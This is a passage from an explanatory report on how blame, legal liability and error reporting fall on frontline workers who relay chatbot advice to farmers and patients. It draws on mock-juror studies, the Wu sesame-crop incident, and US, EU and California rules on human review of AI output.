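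After 1997, Funceme limited its contact with journalists and relied mainly on press releases. This exposed the agency to less criticism but gave it fewer chances to explain what a probability meant. Farmers benefited more when the agency began training extension agents to interpret the forecasts and the state stopped tying seed and credit to the forecasts. But the misunderstanding has lasted. CASTAC (2023), a blog by anthropologists who study technology, describes farming families in Ceará who consider a forecast wrong if their own community gets more or less rain than it "promised", although each forecast covers a whole region.

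Patt draws a similar lesson from Zimbabwe in *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*. Events there after the 1997–98 season suggested that one forecast people saw as wrong could lower their trust for years.

Explaining forecasts in person may help. In *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*, Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) studied what happened when Zimbabwean farmers could discuss forecasts in workshops. Farmers who used the forecasts had better harvests relative to their own past yields, and these discussions had the most influence on whether farmers used them. Because the farmers chose whether to use the forecasts, differences between farmers may explain part of the gain. Still, an agent who has discussed a doubtful answer with farmers is probably in a better position after a failure than one who only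 read it out.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, who had limited control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who takes the blame in this way protects the technology instead.

One of her main examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

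The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running during weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. News reports still focused on human error. A presidential commission recommended better control-room design but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

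An extension agent is in a similar position when he reads out a dose from a chatbot that he cannot check. He did not choose the model or its sources, but he is the person the farmer knows. Calling him the "human in the loop", as the director of Ulangizi does, could make matters worse. If a charity has said that its workers check every answer, a wrong dose that reaches a farm looks like the worker's failure to check, and people may never ask why the model recommended it.

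The comparison is weaker for workers with more control, so Elish's idea fits a worker who reads out answers much better than one who gets a second opinion. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments and an overheating reactor. An agent can often look at the crop, read the label or come back the next day. A clinician at Penda writes her own plan before reading the model's comments, so much of what happens next is her decision.

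Her evidence also consists of a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them. It shows that blame can fall on the nearest human, but not how often it does.

### Experiments on shared mistakes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame in imaginary cases where two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

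Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve the technology, and therefore the manufacturers, of blame.

Wrong advice that a worker passes on is a shared mistake of this kind, because the model produced the error and the worker failed to stop it. However, a worker may have no way to tell that a dose is wrong, whereas a human driver can usually see a pedestrian. People who understood this might blame the worker less, since in Malle's theory blame depends partly on whether the person could have prevented the harm.

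In the first experiment of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person had worked with an AI rather than another human. The paper proposes that this difference is related to how much autonomy people perceive. The finding is relevant to Ulangizi because agents now ask the chatbot questions they used to take to a government officer. If the result holds there, an agent who relays the chatbot's mistake will be blamed more than one who relayed the officer's.

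Other experiments had different results. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally. They conclude that the result depends on what the researchers compare. Awad's finding is the closest to the frontline worker's situation because it concerns a human and a machine that both made a mistake in the same case.

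### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Some people blame the AI itself, which cannot pay compensation or be punished. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 American mock jurors to find out who would get that blame if the AI could not. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Participants first divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the company that provided the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

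In the first round, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI. In the second, participants moved that blame to the user or the victim in between 27% and 73% of the judgements where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

Suppose a juror in a case about a ruined crop gives 40% of the fault to the company, 30% to the extension agent who used the chatbot, 10% to the farmer and 20% to the AI. If the juror then divides the AI's 20% in proportion to the other shares, the company ends up with 50%, the agent with 37.5% and the farmer with 12.5%. The agent and the farmer together take on half of the AI's share of the blame, though neither of them built it.

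The mock jurors read short descriptions of strangers, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a village would judge an agent it has known for years. But the experiment does show that people who blame the machine do not reliably hold the company behind it responsible. Telling a recipient about the chatbot may therefore protect the worker less than one might hope.

### Following the model and overriding it

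Two other mock-juror studies looked at whether doctors get more blame for following an AI or for going against it. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected it. Participants thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation for standard care than to reject it, but they saw no comparable advantage in rejecting a recommendation for unusual care.

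In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a case in which a patient was suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

Together, these results make agreeing with the model the safer choice for a doctor. If both are wrong, the model's agreement suggests that the mistake was easy to make, but if she overrode correct advice, the record shows that she had been given the right answer. Both studies concern doctors and American jurors, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a village agent.

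The asymmetry also depends on whether the person assigning blame knows what the model recommended. A farmer who has never heard of the chatbot will blame the agent equally for copying its error or making his own. A supervisor with access to the log can tell which happened, so logs that help find the model's mistakes can also make workers afraid to disagree with it.

### What a worker would do to avoid blame

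The table shows the choice facing a worker who thinks only about blame. The units are invented. She gets 1 unit of blame if she follows wrong advice, 3 if she overrides right advice, because her supervisor can see the override in the log, and 0.1 if she says nothing. The last two columns show her average blame when she thinks the advice has an 8% or a 30% chance of being wrong.

| Worker's choice | Blame if the model is right | Blame if the model is wrong | Average at 8% | Average at 30% |
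|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Override the model | 3 | 0 | 2.76 | 2.10 |
| Say nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The safest choice is to copy the model at 8% and to say nothing at 30%. She would override the model only if she were about 97% sure it was wrong.

A formula shows what drives the choice between following and overriding. Let π again be the worker's own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, F the blame for following wrong advice and O the blame for overriding right advice. Following brings less blame on average when

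π < O / (F + O).

With the values in the table, the worker would rather follow than override any answer she thinks is less than 75% likely to be wrong. But if a good answer does a fifth as much good as a bad one does harm, as in earlier examples, the recipient is better off with no advice than with an answer that is more than about 17% likely to be wrong. Between 17% and 75%, copying the model protects the worker but leaves the recipient worse off than no advice would.

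Blame proportional to the harm would not distort the worker's choice in this way. F would be 1 and O would be 0.2, so she would switch from following to overriding at 17%, which is where the recipient would want her to switch. The distortion arises when supervisors treat disagreement with the model as a serious offence in itself.

Silence sometimes helps the recipient too, since no advice is better than advice with a 30% chance of being wrong. But the worker in the table would also withhold advice with only a 12% chance of being wrong, and that harms the recipient. Her silence also does harm when she has a better plan of her own but is afraid to suggest it.

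The blame for staying silent depends on what people expect. In Ceará, farmers knew the government had seed and was holding it back. Someone who asks directly about their sick goat will also notice if the agent avoids answering. An agent can most safely stay silent about problems nobody has asked about, such as early signs of disease in a neighbour's field.

A programme could reduce the penalty for overriding the model by asking workers to write down their reason at the time. A clinician in the Kenyan trial who ignored a red alert for a good reason could have protected herself by recording it in one sentence. Supervisors could also review a sample of decisions without knowing how they turned out, so that workers are not blamed for sensible overrides that happen to end badly.

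### A sesame crop lost without a worker

In July 2026, Wu, a 67-year-old sesame farmer in China's Anhui province, lost his crop after asking a chatbot for advice himself. According to The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026), all the seedlings on his 10 hectares died, at an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan (over $20,000).

Wu had used the chatbot for more than a year. He doubted it at first but came to rely on it because its answers had been good. On 10 July, according to 愛傳媒's *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026), he asked how to weed a rice field, then how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame, and finally for a complete plan he could carry out by drone. The chatbot recommended two herbicides and two insecticides. One of the herbicides, fomesafen, is used on soybeans but kills sesame when sprayed over the whole field, and the seedlings were withering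 the next day.

The Chinese outlet Litchi News examined Wu's conversation with the chatbot in a report that 凤凰网 also published as *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). When Wu asked what had gone wrong, the chatbot correctly identified fomesafen as the cause. A second question before he sprayed, such as whether each product was safe for sesame, might therefore have saved the crop.

Wu blamed the chatbot for not warning him, but he had never noticed the small print at the top of the conversation, a warning that AI output could be wrong and needed checking. A customer service representative said that the software had no knowledge base and combined public information from the internet. The company recorded his loss and promised to look for the source of the error. When 愛傳媒 published its story on 1 August, the company had not announced a result or any compensation.

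Much of the public lesson was aimed at users. 深圳新闻网's *农户误信AI建议150亩芝麻全毁* (2026) reports that the state broadcaster CCTV told people to check AI advice repeatedly where safety is at stake. *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm linked to AI, lists Wu as both a deployer of the system and a person harmed by it. It adds that nobody has publicly confirmed which product he used.

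No frontline worker was involved, and some of the blame that might have gone to one went to the victim. A worker who knew fomesafen from soybean fields could have prevented the loss, but one who didn't know it might have passed on the same plan and been blamed for it. The herbicide seller was the closest thing to a frontline worker in this case. A lawyer quoted by 愛傳媒 said responsibility could depend on whether the seller had explained which crops the herbicide was for, what warnings the platform gave, and whether Wu had read the label.

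### The case for holding the worker to account

Wu's experience also supports having a named person to blame. He could complain only to a customer service desk, whereas a farmer who got bad advice from an agent can find the agent, ask for an explanation, complain to his employer and warn her neighbours. An agent who expects this has good reason to read the label before giving advice.

Public extension agents answer mainly to managers, so they already face little pressure from farmers. If farmers accepted "the chatbot said so" as an excuse for bad advice, agents would have even less reason to do the job well and might stop checking the model's answers altogether.

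Blame improves advice only if the worker could have acted differently. A worker who has a dosage chart might look up a dose for fear of blame, but one without a chart will mostly learn to keep quiet or to repeat the model's advice exactly.

A village agent cannot pay for a lost harvest. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more. A recipient may need the worker to explain what happened and the organisation behind the tool to pay for the loss.

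A programme could agree on this division of responsibility before anything goes wrong. The worker would answer for whether she looked at the crop, described it accurately, passed on the dose and precautions, and came back when she had promised. The organisation would answer for errors in the model's advice that she had no practical way to detect. It would have to tell recipients this under its own name, since people cannot hold an organisation responsible if they have never heard of it. It should also be clear about which decisions are its own, because Funceme was so well known in Ceará that people blamed it for seed that another department had held back.

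## What the law expects of the worker

A programme can divide responsibility between its workers and the organisation behind the model, but a court or regulator may divide it differently. Parts of American and European law already treat the professional who stands between a product and the public as the safeguard. Most of these rules come from health care, and they rest on different assumptions about what the professional can see and do.

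### The learned intermediary

In the United States, the maker of a product normally has to warn the people who will use it. Prescription drugs are an exception. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by telling the prescribing doctor about the risks, and the doctor decides what to tell the patient. If the doctor knew about a side effect and did not mention it, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but usually cannot sue the maker for failing to warn her.

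American courts were applying this rule by the late 1940s. Its name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals case about an antimalarial drug that had damaged a patient's eyesight. Alabama's highest court accepted the rule in 1984 as an "understandable exception" to the general duty to warn users, according to Reed Smith's 50-state survey, *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*.

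Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) gives three premises behind the doctrine: doctors have the specialised knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, they deal with the patient directly, and they can best tailor the information to that patient. Bexis (2026), a blogger on the defence side of drug litigation, quotes a ruling that adds a practical reason: requiring every provider involved in a treatment to give separate warnings could undermine the patient's relationship with the prescribing doctor.

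Courts have made exceptions where the rule's assumptions don't hold. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a nurse at a county clinic in Texas gave a baby a polio vaccine with no doctor present. The maker's leaflet warned that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause polio. The nurse had read it but did not pass the warning on to the mother, and the baby developed polio. An appeals court upheld a verdict against the maker, which could have foreseen that nobody at such a clinic would make an individual medical judgement. Massachusetts made an exception for contraceptive pills in 1985, partly because women often choose the pill themselves and see the doctor only about once a year. New Jersey made another in 1999 for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients. Most states have not adopted either of these two exceptions.

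The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, stated the principle behind the vaccine cases more generally in 1998. A maker must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health professionals will not be able to reduce the risk.

### Whether AI developers should get the same protection

If courts extended the doctrine to AI, a developer could meet its duty to warn by telling the frontline worker what kinds of mistakes the model makes. The case for this is strongest when a clinician uses the model for a second opinion, because she has examined the patient and made her own plan, and the developer usually cannot reach the patient. A developer that had to warn every recipient might attach the same general caution to every answer.

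A drug's known risks are much the same in every packet, so the maker can list them and a doctor can learn them. The developer of a language model, by contrast, rarely knows which answers will be wrong. It can tell workers that about 8% of answers contain an error, but this makes them warier without helping them find the errors.

The premise of specialised knowledge also fails when a worker consults the model because he does not know the dose. The health workers in Kano followed good and bad recommendations at nearly the same rate, so they were hardly in a position to reduce the risk. A developer that had read those results would have reason to know this, and under the American Law Institute's principle would then have to warn patients directly.

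The law could instead place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm with the least effort. Suppose 1,000 workers each receive 500 answers a year that include a dose, and looking up a dose takes one minute. They would spend about 8,300 hours a year checking. A pharmacist could check all 2,000 doses in the tool's database in 500 hours, at 15 minutes each, and the software could then insert the checked doses directly. On these figures, the developer should be responsible for doses. But only the worker can easily find out whether the patient is pregnant or the farmer has already sprayed.

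A single rule for all medical AI would also cover very different products. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, describe a range from autonomous systems that diagnose diabetic eye disease to general chatbots that answer health questions. With the autonomous systems, there may be no doctor between the tool and the patient. Lanphear, in *AI Enters the Exam Room*, treats it as an open question how courts will apply existing doctrines to technology whose work resembles medical judgement. Even if courts extended the rule fully to medical AI, it would protect developers only against claims about warnings, and a patient could still argue that the tool itself was defective.

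### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean that the maker needs the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the version of its guidance in force since 29 January 2026, explains how the agency applies them:

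1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives the professional recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

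Under the fourth criterion, the professional's review in effect replaces the agency's. The FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by telling the professional in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which facts about the patient are missing or unexpected. The last item could reveal omissions like those in the Kano notes. A description of the training data would be much less useful to someone judging whether a particular dose is right.

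In one of the FDA's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can avoid device regulation in practice. Software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours is a device, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. Earlier guidance considered urgency under the third criterion, but the FDA now considers it under the fourth (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). Software that gives a single answer fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

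The FDA recognises automation bias, which includes missing a problem because the software raised no alert, and notes that urgency makes it worse. But long queues can also leave workers short of time. Clinicians at Penda have little time to review anything, even when no single decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

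The test also depends on what the software is intended to let professionals do. A developer can meet the fourth criterion by making the basis of each recommendation available, even if most users never look at it. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can use the software as intended, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, although the FDA does not enforce the device rules for some lower-risk functions. The same advice can therefore fall under different rules depending on who uses the software. If a nurse reads a recommendation to a patient word for word, the patient hears the same advice a patient-facing app would have given, but the nurse's software can still qualify as a tool for professionals.

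### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the "provider", which develops a system, and the "deployer", which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. It must also enable them to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

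Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority matters because of the incentives that blame creates. If a caseworker can technically override a recommendation but her manager punishes her for doing so, she has little authority in practice. Awareness and training are weaker protections. The health workers in Kano had such training and still followed many unhelpful recommendations.

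These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits or services, including health care. It also covers systems that sort emergency calls or decide which emergency patients to treat first, but not farming advice. Clinical software can also be high-risk if EU safety law already covers it as a product. A tool that helps a benefits office decide whether to pay a claimant would normally be high-risk, but one that helps a charity's adviser explain the rules to the same claimant probably would not.

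Article 6 exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only improve the result of work a person has already completed. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which tools that assess a claimant's income or health usually do, even if they only offer a second opinion.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally stay exempt until their design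 changes significantly.

### California's notice and its exemption

California's AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, has been in force since January 2025. A clinic, hospital or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a recorded message. Messages about appointments or bills need no notice.

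California also doesn't require a notice that AI wrote a message if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law does not define a review. It sets no minimum time and does not require the provider to know the patient, look anything up, or record what they changed. If the faulty drafts in the Baltimore–Washington experiment had been real messages in California, the doctors who missed the errors could have sent them to patients without the notice.

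The exemption makes sense when a doctor has rewritten half of a draft, because the draft is then her own and a notice would lower the patient's trust for little benefit. But a clinic that wants to avoid this loss of trust has an incentive to let somebody just click "approve". Metnick, a health care lawyer, reports concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics to strengthen their reviews to keep them from becoming a rubber stamp.

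Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of the high-risk systems in Annex III to tell people that they are subject to such a system if it makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty applies even when a human reviews the system's output.

### Who answers for a missed error

California lawmakers have also tried to stop companies from escaping liability by blaming the worker. State law already bars a defendant that developed or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses a bill that would also bar the argument that a health worker's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Under the March 2026 version, a developer could still argue that the worker shared the fault, but could not use the worker's mistake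 to avoid all liability.

The bill would also have banned employers from punishing workers who used good judgement in overriding a tool, or who followed one the employer had approved. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, says it would prevent companies from scapegoating workers. The California Hospital Association and its allies object that workers could override the software without supervision, and say clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". In Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 Rage Against the Machine*, a spokesman for the association worries that the bill would protect clinicians whose overrides harm patients. Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replies that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care.

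The legislature passed AB 2575. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed protections for licensed providers' professional judgement when AI is involved in care (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). But he vetoed two other AI bills that labour leaders wanted for health workers (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). It is therefore safer to treat the terms of AB 2575 as a proposal than as settled law.

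The table compares the four main regimes.

| Regime | Who must check | What they must be able to see | Who is liable if they miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned intermediary doctrine (drugs) | The prescribing doctor | The maker's warnings about the drug | The doctor if careless, or the maker if its warning was inadequate |
| FDA test | A licensed, registered or certified health professional | The basis of each recommendation, including gaps in the patient's data | The test does not settle this, so ordinary injury law applies |
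| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained people with authority to intervene | The system's limits, and output they can interpret and override | Providers and deployers can face fines for breaching their duties, and other laws govern compensation |
| AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider, if the clinic wants to omit the notice | The message itself | Malpractice law covers the error, and AB 3030 penalises only a missing notice |

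A worker can satisfy a regulator's requirement and still lose a lawsuit. If a nurse in California reads a draft and overlooks a wrong dose, the clinic has complied with AB 3030, but the patient can still sue for negligence.

### Workers outside the rules

None of these regimes governs what a lead farmer tells a neighbour in Malawi or what an ASHA tells a family in Rajasthan. Similar workers in the United States or Europe would often fall outside them too. Agricultural advice involves no patient or prescribing doctor. American pesticide law instead makes it illegal to use a pesticide in a way that contradicts its label, so the person who sprays is the last check.

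In health care, the rules can be stricter when the worker has no licence. The FDA's exemption requires a health professional who is licensed, registered or certified, so a tool for community health workers with no such credential would probably count as a device. A California clinic would still have to give the patient the notice if such a worker were the only person to review an AI-written message. Under the April version of another California bill, described in California State Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), no clinical decision could rest solely on the output of decision-support software. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) reports that the bill the legislature passed would stop AI from instructing unlicensed staff to do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

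That rule protects patients where a licensed professional is available. In a village without one, it could take away the tool without providing anyone better. Patients would then depend on the worker's unaided plan, although in Kano those plans were hardly worse than the ones written with the model's comments.

Some volunteers may not count as deployers under the EU Act, which excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A charity that gives its volunteers a high-risk tool would have to train them. But a volunteer who opens a general chatbot on her own phone might have no duties under Article 26, and the charity might have none either if it did not know she was using it.

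### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to overrule the machine, and others require the official's involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot.

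He thinks a rule that fails to catch errors can also do harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt and lets both the vendor and the agency blame the human when something goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his more practical observation that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green would shift the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that case and could reject it. For a tool like Pezego-HITL, planted errors could help show whether the officers' checks do more good than harm. None of the four regimes requires anyone to measure the effect of such checks.

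The findings on frontline workers support much of Green's argument but suggest an answer to part of it. Workers are well placed to notice advice that does not suit local conditions, so a law could make them responsible for catching that kind of error and make the developer responsible for errors in doses. Green's objection would apply mainly to laws that make workers responsible for catching every error.

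Defenders of human oversight can also argue that it does more than catch errors. A claimant who disagrees with a benefits decision needs somebody who can listen to her and change the decision, even if that person is bad at spotting the model's mistakes in advance. This is a reason to give claimants a right of appeal, but an agency should not describe that right as a safety check.

Another reply is that the tools will spread with or without the rules. If a ministry stopped requiring officers to review a chatbot's drafts but kept the chatbot, farmers would lose even the few corrections officers make. Green's proposal avoids this by making adoption depend on the evidence, which works when an agency decides whether to buy a system. It has much less effect on a caseworker who consults a chatbot on her own phone, because no agency decided to adopt it.

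## How reports of bad advice get back to the model

Green proposes that agencies test human oversight before they adopt a tool. Once workers are using the tool, the people who run it also need to hear about advice that went wrong so they can correct the mistakes. Many of these reports have to come through the worker who passed the advice on, and research on AI tools and on medicines suggests that few get through.

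### From a dead goat to a corrected answer

Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose for a sick goat, an agent reads out the answer, and the goat dies. The owner will almost certainly notice the death, but many bad outcomes are harder to notice. Too weak a dose may only prolong an illness, and poor planting advice may shrink a harvest by a tenth when the farmer could not have predicted its size. The owner also has to connect the outcome with the advice. The goat was already sick, so she may blame the disease, and if she does not know about the chatbot, she can suspect only the medicine or the agent.

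She then has to tell the agent. She may not want to complain in front of her neighbours at a village meeting, and if she has lost trust in him, she may stop coming. The agent then has to report the death, but he may keep quiet for fear of being blamed, because he read out the answer himself.

Finally, the report has to reach somebody who can fix the cause. With Ulangizi, the cause could be the ministry's manual, the translation software, the language model or the agent's description of the goat. A report that the goat died is not enough to identify which. An investigator would need the question, the answer and what the agent told the owner, but the chat log contains only the first two.

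A chatbot can also give workers less reason to check on patients afterwards. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes an ASHA who mixed up the vaccines for two babies, aged 2.5 and 3.5 months, in a crowded session. She asked ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs, and it answered that she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She relaxed, and said that otherwise she would have visited the children's homes "again and again" to make sure they were well. The answer may have been right, but if it was wrong, those visits would have been her best chance of finding out.

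Reports have a shorter route back to the model when a worker spots an error before passing the advice on, because the recipient plays no part and the worker only has to report it. The Nigerian trial measured how often that happened.

### Three error reports from 642 patients

After each patient, the health workers in Kano answered yes-or-no questions about the model's comments. Abaluck and colleagues have the answers for 642 of the 660 patients. The workers reported an error by the model for 0.5% of the 642, or about three patients. But at the end of their time in the study, ten of the 18 workers (56%) who answered a question about errors agreed that the model's advice had contained some.

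Abaluck and colleagues think paperwork may explain the difference, because a worker who reported an error also had to document it. The trial did not test this explanation. The two figures are also closer than they look, because each worker saw 25 to 40 patients and a single error among them was enough for a "yes" at the end. If ten workers had each noticed and reported one error, the rate would have been 1.6%, about three times the recorded figure.

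Other figures from the trial suggest that workers disagreed with the model far more often than that. For these patients, the model made about 850 recommendations that would have moved the worker's plan away from the physician's, though some of these may have been sound. Workers left out more than 500 of them but reported only three errors. Counting the recommendations they left out would not show which advice was bad, because they turned down good recommendations at nearly the same rate.

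### What a count of reports can hide

The number of correct error reports that a programme receives is

N × p × v × u,

where N is the number of answers, p the share that are wrong, v the share of errors that workers notice, and u the share of those that they report. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. If workers notice a third of the 5,000 errors and report one in twenty of those, about 83 reports arrive, or one for every 60 errors.

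The table shows four different changes that would each halve the count to 42 reports the next year. A manager who sees the drop may conclude that the model has improved, even if something else caused it.

| What changed | Errors | Share that workers notice | Share of those that they report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 5,000 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 | 83 |
| The model improved | 2,500 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 | 42 |
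| Workers checked less | 5,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 | 42 |
| Reporting took more effort | 5,000 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 40 | 42 |
| The model got worse and workers checked much less | 7,500 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 20 | 42 |

Several of these changes can happen together. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so workers may check less as the model improves. If the number of errors and the share that workers notice both halved, reports would fall by three-quarters, and the improvement would look much larger than it was.

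A rising count is also hard to interpret. Reports of drug reactions in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Medicines are very unlikely to have become ten times as dangerous in six years, so most of the increase probably came from better reporting.

Some reports will also be mistaken. If workers wrongly reported one in every thousand of the 95,000 correct answers, they would add 95 false reports to the 83 true ones. In interviews, ASHABot's users mentioned only two disagreements with the chatbot, and according to Ramjee and colleagues it was right both times. One ASHA believed people should take iron tablets at night after food, while the chatbot recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her.

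If the programme can withdraw planted errors before they reach a recipient, it could use them to estimate how many real errors each report represents. For example, if workers reported 10 out of 600 planted errors, each report of a real error would represent about 60 real errors.

### How well professionals report drug reactions

Health professionals have long reported suspected drug reactions to national authorities, so researchers have been able to measure what share of these reactions they report. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) compares the reactions found through intensive monitoring with those that professionals had reported. Across 37 studies in 12 countries, a median of 94% went unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

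Serious reactions often went unreported too. In five studies of general practice, 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the figure was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. But it also cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions, so high reporting rates are possible.

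*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) collected from 65 studies the reasons professionals gave for underreporting.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 85% | 33% |
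| No form at hand | 34% | 37% |
| Doubt that the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The first column, in which ignorance and lethargy look like the main problems, depends partly on what researchers asked about. Among the people who answered, the lack of a form was about as common a reason as ignorance. Training helps, but its effect fades. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change in professionals' attitudes since their previous review in 2009. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that about a third of health professionals there did not know how to report a reaction.

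An AI tool could remove some of these obstacles. A button beside each answer could let the worker send the whole conversation to the programme without filling in a form, and the programme could tell the worker what it did about the report. Doubt about the cause is harder to remove, since easier reporting doesn't help the worker tell whether the medicine or the disease killed the goat.

Drug regulators also have an advantage over chatbot operators. Everyone who takes a drug takes the same substance, so a few reports of the same rare reaction can stand out. A chatbot may make a particular mistake only when someone words the question a certain way, so each of 83 reports could describe a different mistake.

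### Checking plant doctors' records

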